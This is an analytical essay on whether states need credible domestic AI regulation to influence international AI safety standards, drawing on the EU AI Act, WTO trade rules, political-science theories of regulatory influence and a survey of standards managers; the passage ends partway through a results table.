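# Do states need credible domestic rules to shape international AI safety standards?

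## What international AI safety standards are and who writes them

International AI safety standards are rules, test methods and commitments shared by more than one country that aim to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks. No single body writes them. Governments sign some at summits, engineers draft others in committees, and one is a treaty. Politicians and scholars who debate the subject often claim that a state must regulate AI credibly at home before it can shape these standards, since other governments have little reason to adopt rules that that state's own companies can ignore.

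Two cases are hard to reconcile with that claim. The United Kingdom convened the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with no AI statute of its own, and it has made little progress toward one since. In Stephen Mulrenan's *Setting the standards for AI* (International Bar Association, 2026), the London lawyer Robert Dickens describes the British approach as guidance based on principles, which the existing regulators for data, communications and competition each apply to their own sector. The European Union, by contrast, has had an AI Act in force since August 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Yet in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis found that few countries had followed it. Peru had two similar laws and Norway was incorporating the Act into its own legislation,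 but Brazil and Canada had only unfinished drafts, and Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia had all chosen lighter approaches.

Neither case alone is strong evidence. A government can host a meeting without shaping what its guests agree to, and the AI Act's most demanding requirements had not yet taken effect when Bologa counted the copies. Judging either case requires knowing what kind of rule is involved, where governments negotiate it, and what counts as shaping it.

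### Norms, standards and regulations

People use "AI safety standard" loosely for three things that differ in legal force. The weakest is a norm, a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave. One example is the Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. All 38 OECD members and eight other states signed it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). Signing commits them politically to make their best efforts but creates no legal duty for governments or companies.

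The other two have exact definitions in trade law, because governments can use product rules to keep out imports. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds the members of the World Trade Organization, a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that nobody has to follow. A technical regulation may contain the very same text, but compliance is mandatory. Suppose a document explains how a company should log the failures of an AI system. As long as companies choose whether to follow it, it is a standard; once a government makes it a condition of sale, it is a regulation. (EU lawyers also use "Regulation" for a law that binds people and companies directly, without further national legislation. The AI Act is one.)

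### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards can easily take on a legal role, and EU legislators designed the AI Act to give them one. The Act states what a provider must achieve and leaves much of how to achieve it to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support EU law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has set out the procedure as the European Commission, the EU's executive, described it to her office. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), whose experts write a draft. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this publication gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities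 start by assuming that a company following it meets the parts of the law it covers.

The first AI standard to gain legal effect under the EU AI Act was EN 18286, which sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company governs, documents and controls its AI development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which sets duties for providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and soon called it harmonised. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital laws, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that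 it complies.

Under this arrangement, the law and the committees depend on each other. In October 2025 the drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed. The European Union cited the slow preparation of standards among its reasons for amending the Act in 2026. Every rule was originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, now gives 2028. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about the drafting process, whose results can carry legal weight.

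Outside Europe, international standards shape domestic regulation mainly through the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it if one exists or is about to. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues a legitimate objective such as safety and follows the international standard, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone shows otherwise. A government that departs from the standard in a way that may significantly affect trade must notify other members, explain its rule on request and take their comments into account. So a state that gets its preferred method into an international standard has, in effect, set the starting point for product rules in other countries. Article 2.6 also requires members to take a full part,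 within their resources, in preparing international standards for products that they regulate or expect to regulate. It is one of the few provisions of international law that link domestic rule-making to participation in writing standards.

The rule is weaker for AI safety than it looks. A member may set aside an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its objective. The agreement's list of legitimate objectives includes national security, health and the prevention of deception, so a government that found a standard too lax could argue for going further. The agreement also covers products but not services, and AI can be part of either. A chatbot that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The working paper *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* treats how the agreement applies to AI as a separate legal problem. The agreement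 counts a body as international only if its membership is open to at least all WTO members. That would seem to exclude the documents of the G7 and the European standards organisations, however widely companies use them.

### Who writes them

The global counterpart of the European organisations is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national standards organisations meet. Governments also work through political bodies and a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release from December 2025, lists the network's ten members. It also reports that Britain coordinates the network, which had replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in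 its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the treaty.

| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Negotiated declaration that each government may sign or refuse | No |
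| ISO/IEC joint committee on AI | National standards organisations and their experts | Consensus, then a ballot with one vote per country | Not by itself; WTO members should base product rules on it |
| CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | European standards organisations and their experts | Consensus and voting, then review by the Commission | Not by itself; presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it |
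| OECD Recommendation on AI | 38 members and eight other states | Agreement among member governments | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven governments and the EU, with other states as "Friends" | Agreement among the G7 | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Agreement on shared best practice | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council members, the EU and eleven other states in the negotiations | Treaty text that each party signs and then ratifies | Yes, for parties that ratify once it is in force |

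International AI agreements rarely combine broad membership with legal force. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, secured agreement from 193 countries for its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, but it is not binding. The Council of Europe's convention would bind, but Golpayegani and colleagues counted only 18 countries and the EU among its signatories, and no ratifications by March 2026. Fewer countries helped draft the convention than could sign it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the eleven non-member states in the negotiations included five from Latin America and none from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Few countries hosted the early high-level meetings, either. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Britain,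 South Korea and France led them.

States that dislike the existing venues can create new ones. On 16 July 2026, governments met in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the organization had 29 founding members and soon gained eight more, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but was still settling its leadership and governance. The EU, by contrast, was renewing its push for a global AI pact through established forums such as the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

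### What counts as influence

The political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman define international regulatory influence as a state's ability to move an international rule closer to the one it prefers. Attending or hosting talks, or signing an agreement, does not by itself show influence in this sense. To identify it, researchers need some idea of what the state wanted beforehand and what the others would have agreed to without it. Nobody can observe the second directly, so researchers look for indirect evidence, of which three kinds matter most.

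One kind of international AI safety standard is a text that an international body adopts. The OECD's principles served as the basis for the G20's in 2019, so anyone who shaped the OECD's text also helped shape the G20's. More recently, the network of AI safety institutes published its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the document builds most notably on a publication by NIST, the American standards agency, which writes voluntary guidance. If that counts as influence, it came from technical expertise without an enforceable rule behind it.

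Another is a law that other governments copy. Scholars call this copying the *de jure* Brussels effect when the law is the EU's. A legislature can borrow the EU's talk of "risk" and leave out the duties that go with it, so similar wording alone doesn't show that it has adopted the EU's rules.

The last is a change in what companies do. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, companies apply an EU rule worldwide although nothing requires them to do so outside the EU. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use "the Brussels effect" too loosely, and he separates four versions, beginning with EU laws that apply outside the EU by their own terms. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that, in a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, 47% of the firms that cited the Act had their headquarters outside the EU.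 Many of them may sell in the EU and be obeying a law that covers them, rather than adopting its rules voluntarily. The figure also doesn't measure what share of all non-European firms cite the Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) searched more narrowly and found that only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act in its privacy documents.

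### Four properties of domestic rules

The claim that a state needs credible domestic rules combines four properties: whether the rules exist, how strict they are, whether one authority speaks for them, and whether outsiders expect the state to keep and enforce them. A state can have one without the others, so each needs to be tested separately against the record of which states have influenced international standards.

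The existence of rules is the easiest feature to count and probably the least informative. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, covering risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Counting documents would make these jurisdictions look far more alike than they are.

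Stringency is how much a rule demands and how heavily a state can punish a breach. South Korea and the EU both have AI statutes, but their maximum fines differ widely. Bologa puts the highest Korean fine at 30 million won, about €21,000, which is a small sum for a large developer, while the EU's maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover.

Coherence means that one clearly empowered authority speaks for the state on an issue. The United States lacks it. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes an unresolved tension between the federal government and states such as California and New York, which have passed their own AI laws. A foreign negotiator therefore has to guess which American position will last. Britain is harder to classify because it spreads authority over AI across its sector regulators at home but works through a single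 institute in the international network.

Credible rules are rules that outsiders expect a state to enforce and keep, so a modest law can be more credible than a strict one. The CERRE paper treats state control over AI as a matter of both will and ability, since a government may want control but lack the means, or have the means but have committed itself not to use them. The EU's will and ability are both uncertain. It has postponed parts of the Act, but the Commission has also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the frontier AI rules in full, including through fines and removal from the market. The group also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what AI companies tell it, because the most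 demanding obligations still rely on the companies' own declarations.

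## Theory: how domestic rules could give a state influence, and the rival explanations

### The cost of refusing

Long before any country had an AI law, political scientists were asking why some countries' rules spread abroad. In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) asked why American rules had prevailed in some industries and European rules in others. Their answer, which depends on what outsiders expect a state to enforce, is the main theory behind the claim that a state needs credible rules at home.

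If a foreign government complies with a demand to change its rules, its companies have to pay to alter their products or procedures. If it refuses, the state making the demand can condemn those companies, fine them or shut them out of its market. The government complies if it expects refusal to cost its economy more than compliance would.

The size of the demanding state's market determines how much foreign companies could lose. Their risk of losing it depends on whether the state would detect noncompliance and punish it. Bach and Newman make this argument in words, but it implies that the foreign government complies if p × L > C, where L is the loss its companies would suffer if punished, p is the foreign government's estimate of the probability of punishment, and C is the cost of complying.

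A state with a smaller market can have more influence than one with a larger market if its threat to exclude foreign companies is more believable. Suppose a country's companies would lose €10 billion a year if a large neighbour shut them out, and complying with the neighbour's rule would cost €1 billion. If the country puts the chance of exclusion at 5%, its expected loss is only €0.5 billion, so it refuses. A neighbour with a market a fifth as large could threaten a loss of only €2 billion, but if the country put the chance of exclusion at 80%, its expected loss would be €1.6 billion and it would comply.

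The same arithmetic limits what the theory can support. A market worth €100 billion to the country would win compliance even with a 5% chance of enforcement, since the expected loss would be €5 billion. So a large market can make up for weak enforcement unless foreigners think there is no chance of enforcement. But a small state with excellent regulators has little to threaten anyone with. Bach and Newman think good regulation activates the power of a large market, and they don't expect it to replace one. Their theory therefore offers little reason to think that credible domestic rules would give most states influence abroad.

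### Three components of regulatory capacity

Bach and Newman define regulatory capacity as a state's ability to make, monitor and enforce market rules, and divide it into three parts. Regulatory expertise is the skill to spot a problem, devise a rule and check whether companies follow it. Researchers can gauge it from an agency's staff, budget and years of experience. Regulatory coherence means that a single authority speaks for the state. Other countries have little reason to change their laws for an agency whose domestic rivals are pursuing a different policy. Sanctioning authority is the legal power to punish, most directly by banning sales in the market.

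They multiply these components instead of adding them. An agency that cannot detect a breach has nothing to punish, and an agency that can detect breaches but not punish them poses no threat, so a zero on any component should bring the whole to zero. The choice also affects how states rank when nobody scores zero, as these invented scores show:

| | Expertise | Coherence | Sanctioning authority | Sum | Product |
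|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| State B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.081 |

Adding the components puts State B ahead, while multiplying them gives State A more than twice State B's capacity. Under multiplication, a state also gains most by improving its weakest component. If State B raised its expertise from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0, its product would rise only to 0.09. If it raised its sanctioning authority from 0.1 to 0.27, it would match State A.

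Nobody has a reliable scale for these scores. Bach and Newman relied on qualitative judgement and hoped that later researchers would build an index. A researcher who gave State B 0.3 for sanctioning authority would get a product of 0.243, which would reverse the ranking. The model is therefore most useful where one component is close to zero.

AI offers such a case. Most AI safety institutes can test advanced models but cannot punish anyone, so under this model a state whose only AI authority is a safety institute would have almost no regulatory capacity. The model could not easily explain the mark that NIST, the American standards agency, left on the institutes' first joint guidance, if that mark counts as influence.

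### Bradford's five conditions

Companies can also carry a rule abroad before any foreign government has agreed to it. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set global rules this way without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions that must all hold at once.

The jurisdiction's market must be large relative to a company's alternatives. The EU's directive on scrapping old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adapted to it.

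A state also needs regulatory capacity, which Bradford defines much as Bach and Newman do. She treats a preference for strict rules as a separate condition, because a state may have the capacity but not want to use it. Strictness matters because a company that meets the toughest rule can usually sell everywhere. A lenient law can't spread this way, however firmly outsiders expect the state to enforce it, because companies that comply with it still have to do more elsewhere. It can be hard to tell which law is strictest. Almada (2025) argues in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the AI Act may not be stricter than other countries' laws, partly because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights.

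The rule must apply to something that can't easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of the products they buy, but a bank can move its trading elsewhere to avoid a tax on financial transactions.

Finally, the company must find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different places. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, which can be legal, technical or economic. Mergers are legally non-divisible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared it. Google faced technical non-divisibility when it had difficulty separating the data it collected in Europe from the rest. Non-divisibility is economic when a single production line costs less than two. Where companies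 can split their markets easily, they follow EU rules only in the EU. For example, film distributors sold DVDs with different regional codes, and employers follow European labour law in Europe without giving their workers elsewhere the same holidays.

A government chooses how much capacity to build, how strict its rules are and what they apply to. It has much less control over the size of its market or whether companies can make different versions of a product for different markets. In an interview with Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford described the five conditions as a general theory for any jurisdiction, though she thought only the EU met them all at the time. A state could therefore improve its rules considerably and still see no effect abroad.

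Other governments may later adopt the EU's rule themselves. Companies that have paid to meet it for their exports have a reason to lobby for it at home, where it raises costs for competitors that don't export. Bradford says this is how the *de facto* Brussels effect can lead to the *de jure* one. She regards the EU's influence as largely a by-product of its effort to unify its own market, so on her account a state can shape other countries' rules without trying to.

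### Early information and a single voice

In international standards committees, by contrast, members can't vote to exclude one another's companies from a market. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, attribute influence in these committees to institutional complementarity, or how well a country's own standards organisations fit the procedures of the international body.

Choosing a common standard can be what game theorists call a Battle of the Sexes. Suppose Europe and the United States use different methods to test the same product. Both would gain from a common method, but each would prefer its own. If one side gets its method into a draft early, and companies begin to invest in it, the other side does better by following than by holding out. Delegates who arrive late can object, but they would have to persuade others to abandon a text that already works for them.

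A company needs to hear about a draft standard early to influence it early. Newman and Posner, in *Putting the EU in Its Place*, explain why American companies were at a disadvantage in the International Organization for Standardization, where each country has one representative. The United States had several competing standards organisations. Some of these organisations had no voice in the negotiations, and the others had a reason to keep information from their rivals. European organisations formed a hierarchy, which passed news of drafts down to companies and the companies' views back up.

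Mattli and Büthe call the role of such differences "critical though largely accidental" and tested the idea with an online survey of companies. The role is largely accidental because countries built their national systems for domestic purposes, well before international standards mattered so much to trade.

This theory gives a state a reason to organise itself at home but not to pass a law, because it requires something close to coherence and does not involve the power to punish. Bach and Newman cite the Mattli and Büthe study as statistical support for the coherence part of their own model. The study does support that part, but not the part about sanctioning authority, because finding that a single national voice helps in committees doesn't show whether fines do.

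### Market size and the power to walk away

The most direct rival explanation is that other countries follow a state's rules because they want to sell to its buyers. Summarising his book *All Politics Is Global* in the online journal Cato Unbound (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that agreement among the powers with the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, was necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Whether they agreed depended on how much each would have to give up. They have to give up the most in old industries such as farming, whose owners and workers can't easily move to another trade and so lobby hard to keep existing rules.

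Drezner argues that smaller states can obstruct a negotiation but can't determine the result, because a great power can take the issue elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, looked like an awkward place to govern the internet, the United States and the EU set up a new organisation to manage domain names. After a 2001 declaration gave developing countries more freedom over patented medicines, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter terms. If he is right, we should expect competing AI forums too, though the newest one was founded in China, which he did not count among the great powers in 2007.

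If the two large powers disagree, Drezner expects rival standards, as happened with genetically modified crops. The United States and the EU each promoted their own rules in friendly forums, neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split. Bradford argues from the same dispute that the stricter of two equal powers can get companies to follow its rules even while the governments remain deadlocked. Keeping modified and unmodified crops apart requires separate fields, equipment and storage, so some American farmers grew only varieties that the EU had approved. Both accounts can be correct, since Drezner is describing laws and Bradford is describing what farmers planted.

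Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, applies a version of the argument to finance. She treats the United States as dominant because it would lose more by changing its own preferred rule than by changing everyone else's. It therefore acts first and the others react. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether their failure to copy it harms the United States.

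If other countries benefit from copying a rule, it spreads with little pressure. Simmons's example is rules on how much capital banks must hold, since banks from a country without them look risky to their partners. If other countries benefit from doing the opposite, the rule can make defection more attractive. When one country imposes economic sanctions, for example, any country that ignores them can sell to the target at a better price. If defection also harms the leading state, Simmons expects that state to apply political pressure, often through an international body that can monitor and criticise the defectors. If defection does it no harm, the leading state has no reason to care. AI safety could resemble the case where defection does harm, since a country with lax rules might attract developers while an accident there could hurt people elsewhere. Other governments would then be unlikely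 to copy a strict law simply because it existed.

Bach and Newman summarise James Richards's more exact account of how a large market helps in negotiations. When governments negotiate, they consider the reversion point, meaning the rules that apply if the talks fail. A state that can set those rules alone can make failure unpleasant for the other states, which may then accept a treaty that favours that state's companies. Richards studied aviation after the Second World War. When aircraft had to stop often to refuel, Britain's empire gave it control over places where others needed to land. As aircraft improved, that advantage faded and the United States gained leverage from its large share of the aviation market.

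A domestic law is one way to set the reversion point, because it remains in force if negotiations fail. Young points out in *The European Union as a Global Regulator?* that a state with strict rules bargains from a strong position if it can keep non-complying products out of its market, since its own companies are then protected from cheaper competitors. If it can't, its companies bear costs that foreign ones escape, and it may want an agreement more than other states do. The EU made no progress in getting governments to tackle aircraft emissions globally until it decided to include foreign airlines' flights in its own emissions trading scheme. The UN's aviation body then put the subject seriously on its agenda.

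AI safety involves both situations. A government can bar an untested AI product from sale, so a strict law could give it leverage over companies that want to sell there. But it can't keep out a cyberattack launched from abroad with a foreign model, and a strict law gives it much less to bargain with in that case.

Reversion points also help states that want weak rules or none, because these states can accept failed negotiations and hold out for a loose text without having regulated anything. Bach and Newman partly agree, finding that a jurisdiction with a large market but no regulatory capacity can resist change but struggles to offer an alternative that others will adopt. The claim that states need domestic rules is therefore more plausible for governments trying to raise international standards than for those trying to keep them low.

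### Divided politics as an advantage

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) applied this idea to governments. It treats a leader who needs approval at home as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with domestic groups. Putnam calls the set of agreements that domestic groups would accept the win-set.

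Suppose two governments are negotiating how many months developers must spend testing an advanced model before release. The first could get anything from zero to six months approved at home. The second wants long tests, and its legislature would accept three to twelve. A deal is possible anywhere from three to six months. If the second government's legislature then refuses anything below five, the only possible deals are between five and six months, so its negotiator secures a longer minimum without having to persuade the other side. If the legislature insists on at least seven, no deal is possible. Putnam describes how Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the Falkland Islands before the 1982 war, but one government or the other rejected them for domestic reasons.

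This seems to conflict with Bach and Newman's view that coherence is a source of influence. They reply that coherence concerns who has the authority to speak for a state, regardless of how many interests that person has to satisfy. A trade negotiator with a hostile legislature can still be the only person entitled to make an offer. The distinction holds up because a legislature that might reject a deal makes the negotiator's refusals more believable, while a rival agency that might undo the deal makes any promise less believable. One country can have both. Congress's reluctance might help an American negotiator resist a demand on AI, but the unresolved dispute between the federal government and the states makes an American offer harder to rely on.

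Two-level bargaining requires believable domestic constraints. An AI law is one such constraint, but a hostile electorate or a strong industry lobby would also work.

### Learning without a rule-setter

Most of these theories assume that some state wants its own rule to win. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe experimentalist governance, a form of cooperation in which nobody knows the best rule at the start. Governments agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress, and then each tries its own methods. They report their results, review one another's, and revise the goals and measures based on what they learn. Newman and Posner mention this among the methods of cooperation for which some scholars see the EU as a model.

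Sabel and Zeitlin expect the approach to work when problems are uncertain and no participant can impose its own solution. Much of AI safety is uncertain. Researchers still disagree about how to draw out a model's full abilities, and the network of AI safety institutes exists partly to compare methods. Domestic rules would matter in such a system as experiments with results to compare, so others could learn more from a voluntary scheme with good data than from a strict law with none.

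Power still has a role in the theory. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that reluctant parties may join only if the alternative is worse, for example because a court or a powerful government would otherwise impose something nobody likes. Someone must then be able to make the alternative worse, so the reversion point matters here too.

### Capacity compared with whom

Newman and Posner accept that regulatory capacity matters but argue that researchers should measure it relative to that of other powers. An agency with fifty experts may dominate a field in which other powers have none, but have little influence if those powers have five hundred. A state can therefore lose influence because another power has built up its regulators, even if the state's own regulators are as strong as before.

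They combine relative capacity with what they call institutional density, meaning how many international bodies and procedures already exist for making and enforcing rules in a field. This gives four strategies that a major power is likely to choose:

| | Few international institutions | Many international institutions |
|---|---|---|
| One power has much more capacity | Regulatory export: use market access to press its own rules on others | First-mover agenda-setting: make its own rules the starting point for the international text |
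| The powers have similar capacity | Mutual recognition: accept each other's rules as equivalent | Coalition-building: gather allies and compromise |

Accounting rules illustrate mutual recognition. For years the United States made European companies listed on its stock exchanges restate their accounts to fit American rules. In 2007, shortly after the EU introduced provisions to test whether American rules were equivalent to its own, the American regulator agreed to accept foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards. Food safety illustrates coalition-building. The EU's preferences on food are so far from other countries' that it has struggled to change international food standards, despite its size and capable regulators.

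Newman and Posner predict how a power will behave but make no firm prediction about whether it will succeed. They do expect the EU to have less influence when it has to build coalitions than when it can set the agenda first. They also assume two major powers with conflicting preferences, which is harder to assume for AI now that China has its own rules and its own forum. AI already has many international bodies, most without binding powers, so their framework would imply that whichever power has the better regulators will set the agenda, or that powers will build coalitions if none has a clear lead.

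### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Main source of influence | Does the state need credible rules at home? | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capacity | A large market plus a believable threat to punish | Yes, if it wants others to adopt its rules | A large state with weak regulators exports its rules |
| Brussels effect | Companies that apply the strictest rule everywhere | Yes, and strict ones | A lenient or unenforced law changes what companies do worldwide |
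| Institutional complementarity | Early information and a single voice in committees | No, but it needs well-organised standards bodies | Countries with competing standards bodies do just as well |
| Market size | Access to buyers | No | One of two equal markets prevails, or influence shifts while sizes don't |
| Reversion point | A tolerable outcome if talks fail | Mainly if it wants stricter rules than already exist | The state that loses most from failure gets its way |
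| Two-level bargaining | Domestic groups that might reject a deal | No | Negotiators with a free hand get better terms |
| Experimentalist governance | Results that others can learn from | No, but it needs experience to report | One power's text wins at the start and nobody revises it |
| Relative capacity | Better regulators than rival powers have | Yes, and better than its rivals' | A state's influence grows with its capacity even when rivals keep pace |

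Several of these theories can hold at once, because they describe different venues. Bradford's account concerns companies in a market, while Mattli and Büthe's concerns delegates in a committee. Bach and Newman expected capacity to matter in every venue, but left it to others to compare venues. Young did so and found that a large market, capable regulators and strict rules help the EU most when it can exclude others from its market, less in international standard-setting bodies, and least in bargaining where it can't exclude anyone. He argues that strict domestic rules can even be a handicap in standard-setting bodies, because they place the EU further from what other members will accept.

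### Testing the claim

The word "need" makes the claim about credible rules a claim about necessity. Each case in which a state tries to shape an international standard falls into one of four groups:

| | The state gained influence | The state gained no influence |
|---|---|---|
| It already had credible rules | Fits the claim but proves little | Shows that rules aren't enough, though they may still be necessary |
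| It had no credible rules | Counts against the claim | Fits the claim |

Only a state that gained influence without credible rules would directly contradict the claim that states need them. A strict law that nobody abroad follows shows only that rules aren't sufficient, so the claim could be true even if the EU had no influence on AI standards. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park would count against the claim only if its text moved towards what Britain wanted.

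Most people who make the claim probably mean something weaker, that credible rules make influence much more likely. Testing that requires failures as well as successes, and Young complains that research on the EU has concentrated on successes. If states had credible rules in eighteen of twenty successful attempts at influence and in seventy-two of eighty failed ones, the share would be 90% in both groups. The rules would have made no visible difference, but a study of only the successes would miss this. The two successes without rules would still disprove strict necessity.

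Young proposes a scale of influence, because changing how companies behave is easier than changing what governments do, blocking a rival's rule is easier than getting one's own adopted, and shaping a text is easier than getting others to enforce it. A researcher who counts any of these as influence will find it nearly everywhere. If a state without domestic rules blocks an international standard it dislikes, it has moved the outcome towards its preference. That contradicts the claim that all influence requires domestic rules, but not the narrower claim that a state needs them to get its own safety rules adopted.

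Influence can also run the other way, and international rules sometimes produce domestic ones. Bach and Newman found that American regulators had helped to create the European securities agencies that later challenged them. According to Putnam, Germany agreed at the 1978 Bonn summit to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise, and neither government would have got these policies past its opponents at home without the international bargain. WTO members are supposed to base their product rules on international standards, so a strong domestic law may follow from a standard that other countries wrote. Finding that influential states have good rules therefore doesn't show whether the rules or the influence came first.

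Counting only rules that predate the negotiation solves part of this problem. But a government may pass a law because it already expects to lead, and its influence may then come from whatever gave it that expectation rather than from the law.

The effect of a state's rules is hardest to separate from the effect of its market size. Bradford notes that wealthy countries are more likely to want strict regulation and can better afford it, and that their wealth makes their markets attractive to foreign companies. A rich economy can therefore have both strict rules and influence without the rules having caused the influence. Simmons attributes American and British dominance in finance to both the size of their markets and the sophistication of their regulators, without trying to separate the two. Drezner leaves the same ambiguity when he says that the rules come from "governments that regulate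 large markets".

Comparing industries within the United States and the EU helps separate the effect of rules from that of market size, because the overall size of the two economies stays the same while their regulators differ by industry. The comparison helps less if one side also has the larger market in a particular industry. The most informative cases would be a large economy with weak rules and a small one with strong rules. Bach and Newman's cases, like much of this literature, concern the United States and Europe, so they can include the first kind but hardly ever the second.

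## What surveys of firms and controlled experiments show

Researchers cannot rerun a negotiation without a state's domestic rules, so they have used surveys and laboratory experiments instead. The surveys asked companies that work in standards committees how they get what they want. In the experiments, one student acted first and researchers counted how many others followed. Neither method involves a government passing a law, so each tests only part of the claim.

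### A survey of standards managers

Mattli and Büthe's survey produced the first systematic data on who influences international product standards. In 2001 and 2002 they questioned standards managers and technical experts at manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey drew 1,385 responses, a rate of 32%, about twice the norm for business surveys. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli 2010) describes the survey in more detail.

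Managers at most American and European firms expected committees to write more standards internationally (87% and 95% of firms, respectively). European firms were much more likely to think that standards should be developed internationally first (93%, compared with 52% of American firms).

Two existing theories couldn't account for the gap. If influence followed economic power, American and European firms should have fared about equally well, since their economies were evenly matched. If committees simply looked for the best technical solution, as the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli had argued, a firm's home country shouldn't have mattered. Büthe and Mattli suspected that European firms liked international standards because they had more say in them.

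Approval is a poor measure of influence, so the survey also covered how often the first proposal for a new ISO or IEC standard differed from the firm's current practice. On a five-point scale from "rarely" to "very often", American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06. The difference is clearer at the top of the scale, where about 21% of American firms and 9% of European firms said that proposals differed often or very often. Because these were first proposals, the gap existed before the committees had done most of their bargaining.

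The biggest multinationals were still disproportionately American, yet the drafts were closer to European practice. This is evidence against a simple version of the market-size explanation, in which ISO writes down what the biggest companies already do. But the survey answers don't prove that European firms shaped the drafts, because a firm that already follows ISO standards may find new ones familiar even if it didn't help write them.

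### Who takes part

73% of American firms and 79% of European firms rated early involvement as an important or very important reason for their successes, well ahead of any other reason. Büthe and Mattli therefore examined what makes a firm get involved, using an ordered logit, a type of regression for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. It estimates how much each characteristic of a firm changes the firm's chance of being in each category when its other characteristics stay the same.

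Firms took part more if they exported more, if proposals often differed from their practice, if switching would be expensive, or if an employee had already served on a standards committee. Company size made no difference once the model allowed for the rest, which is surprising because firms have to pay for their experts' time and travel. This is how a European firm compared with an otherwise identical American one:

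| How often the firm takes part | Difference in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never | −11.5 |
| Sometimes | −1.2 |
| About half the time | +2.4 |
| Often | +6.9 |
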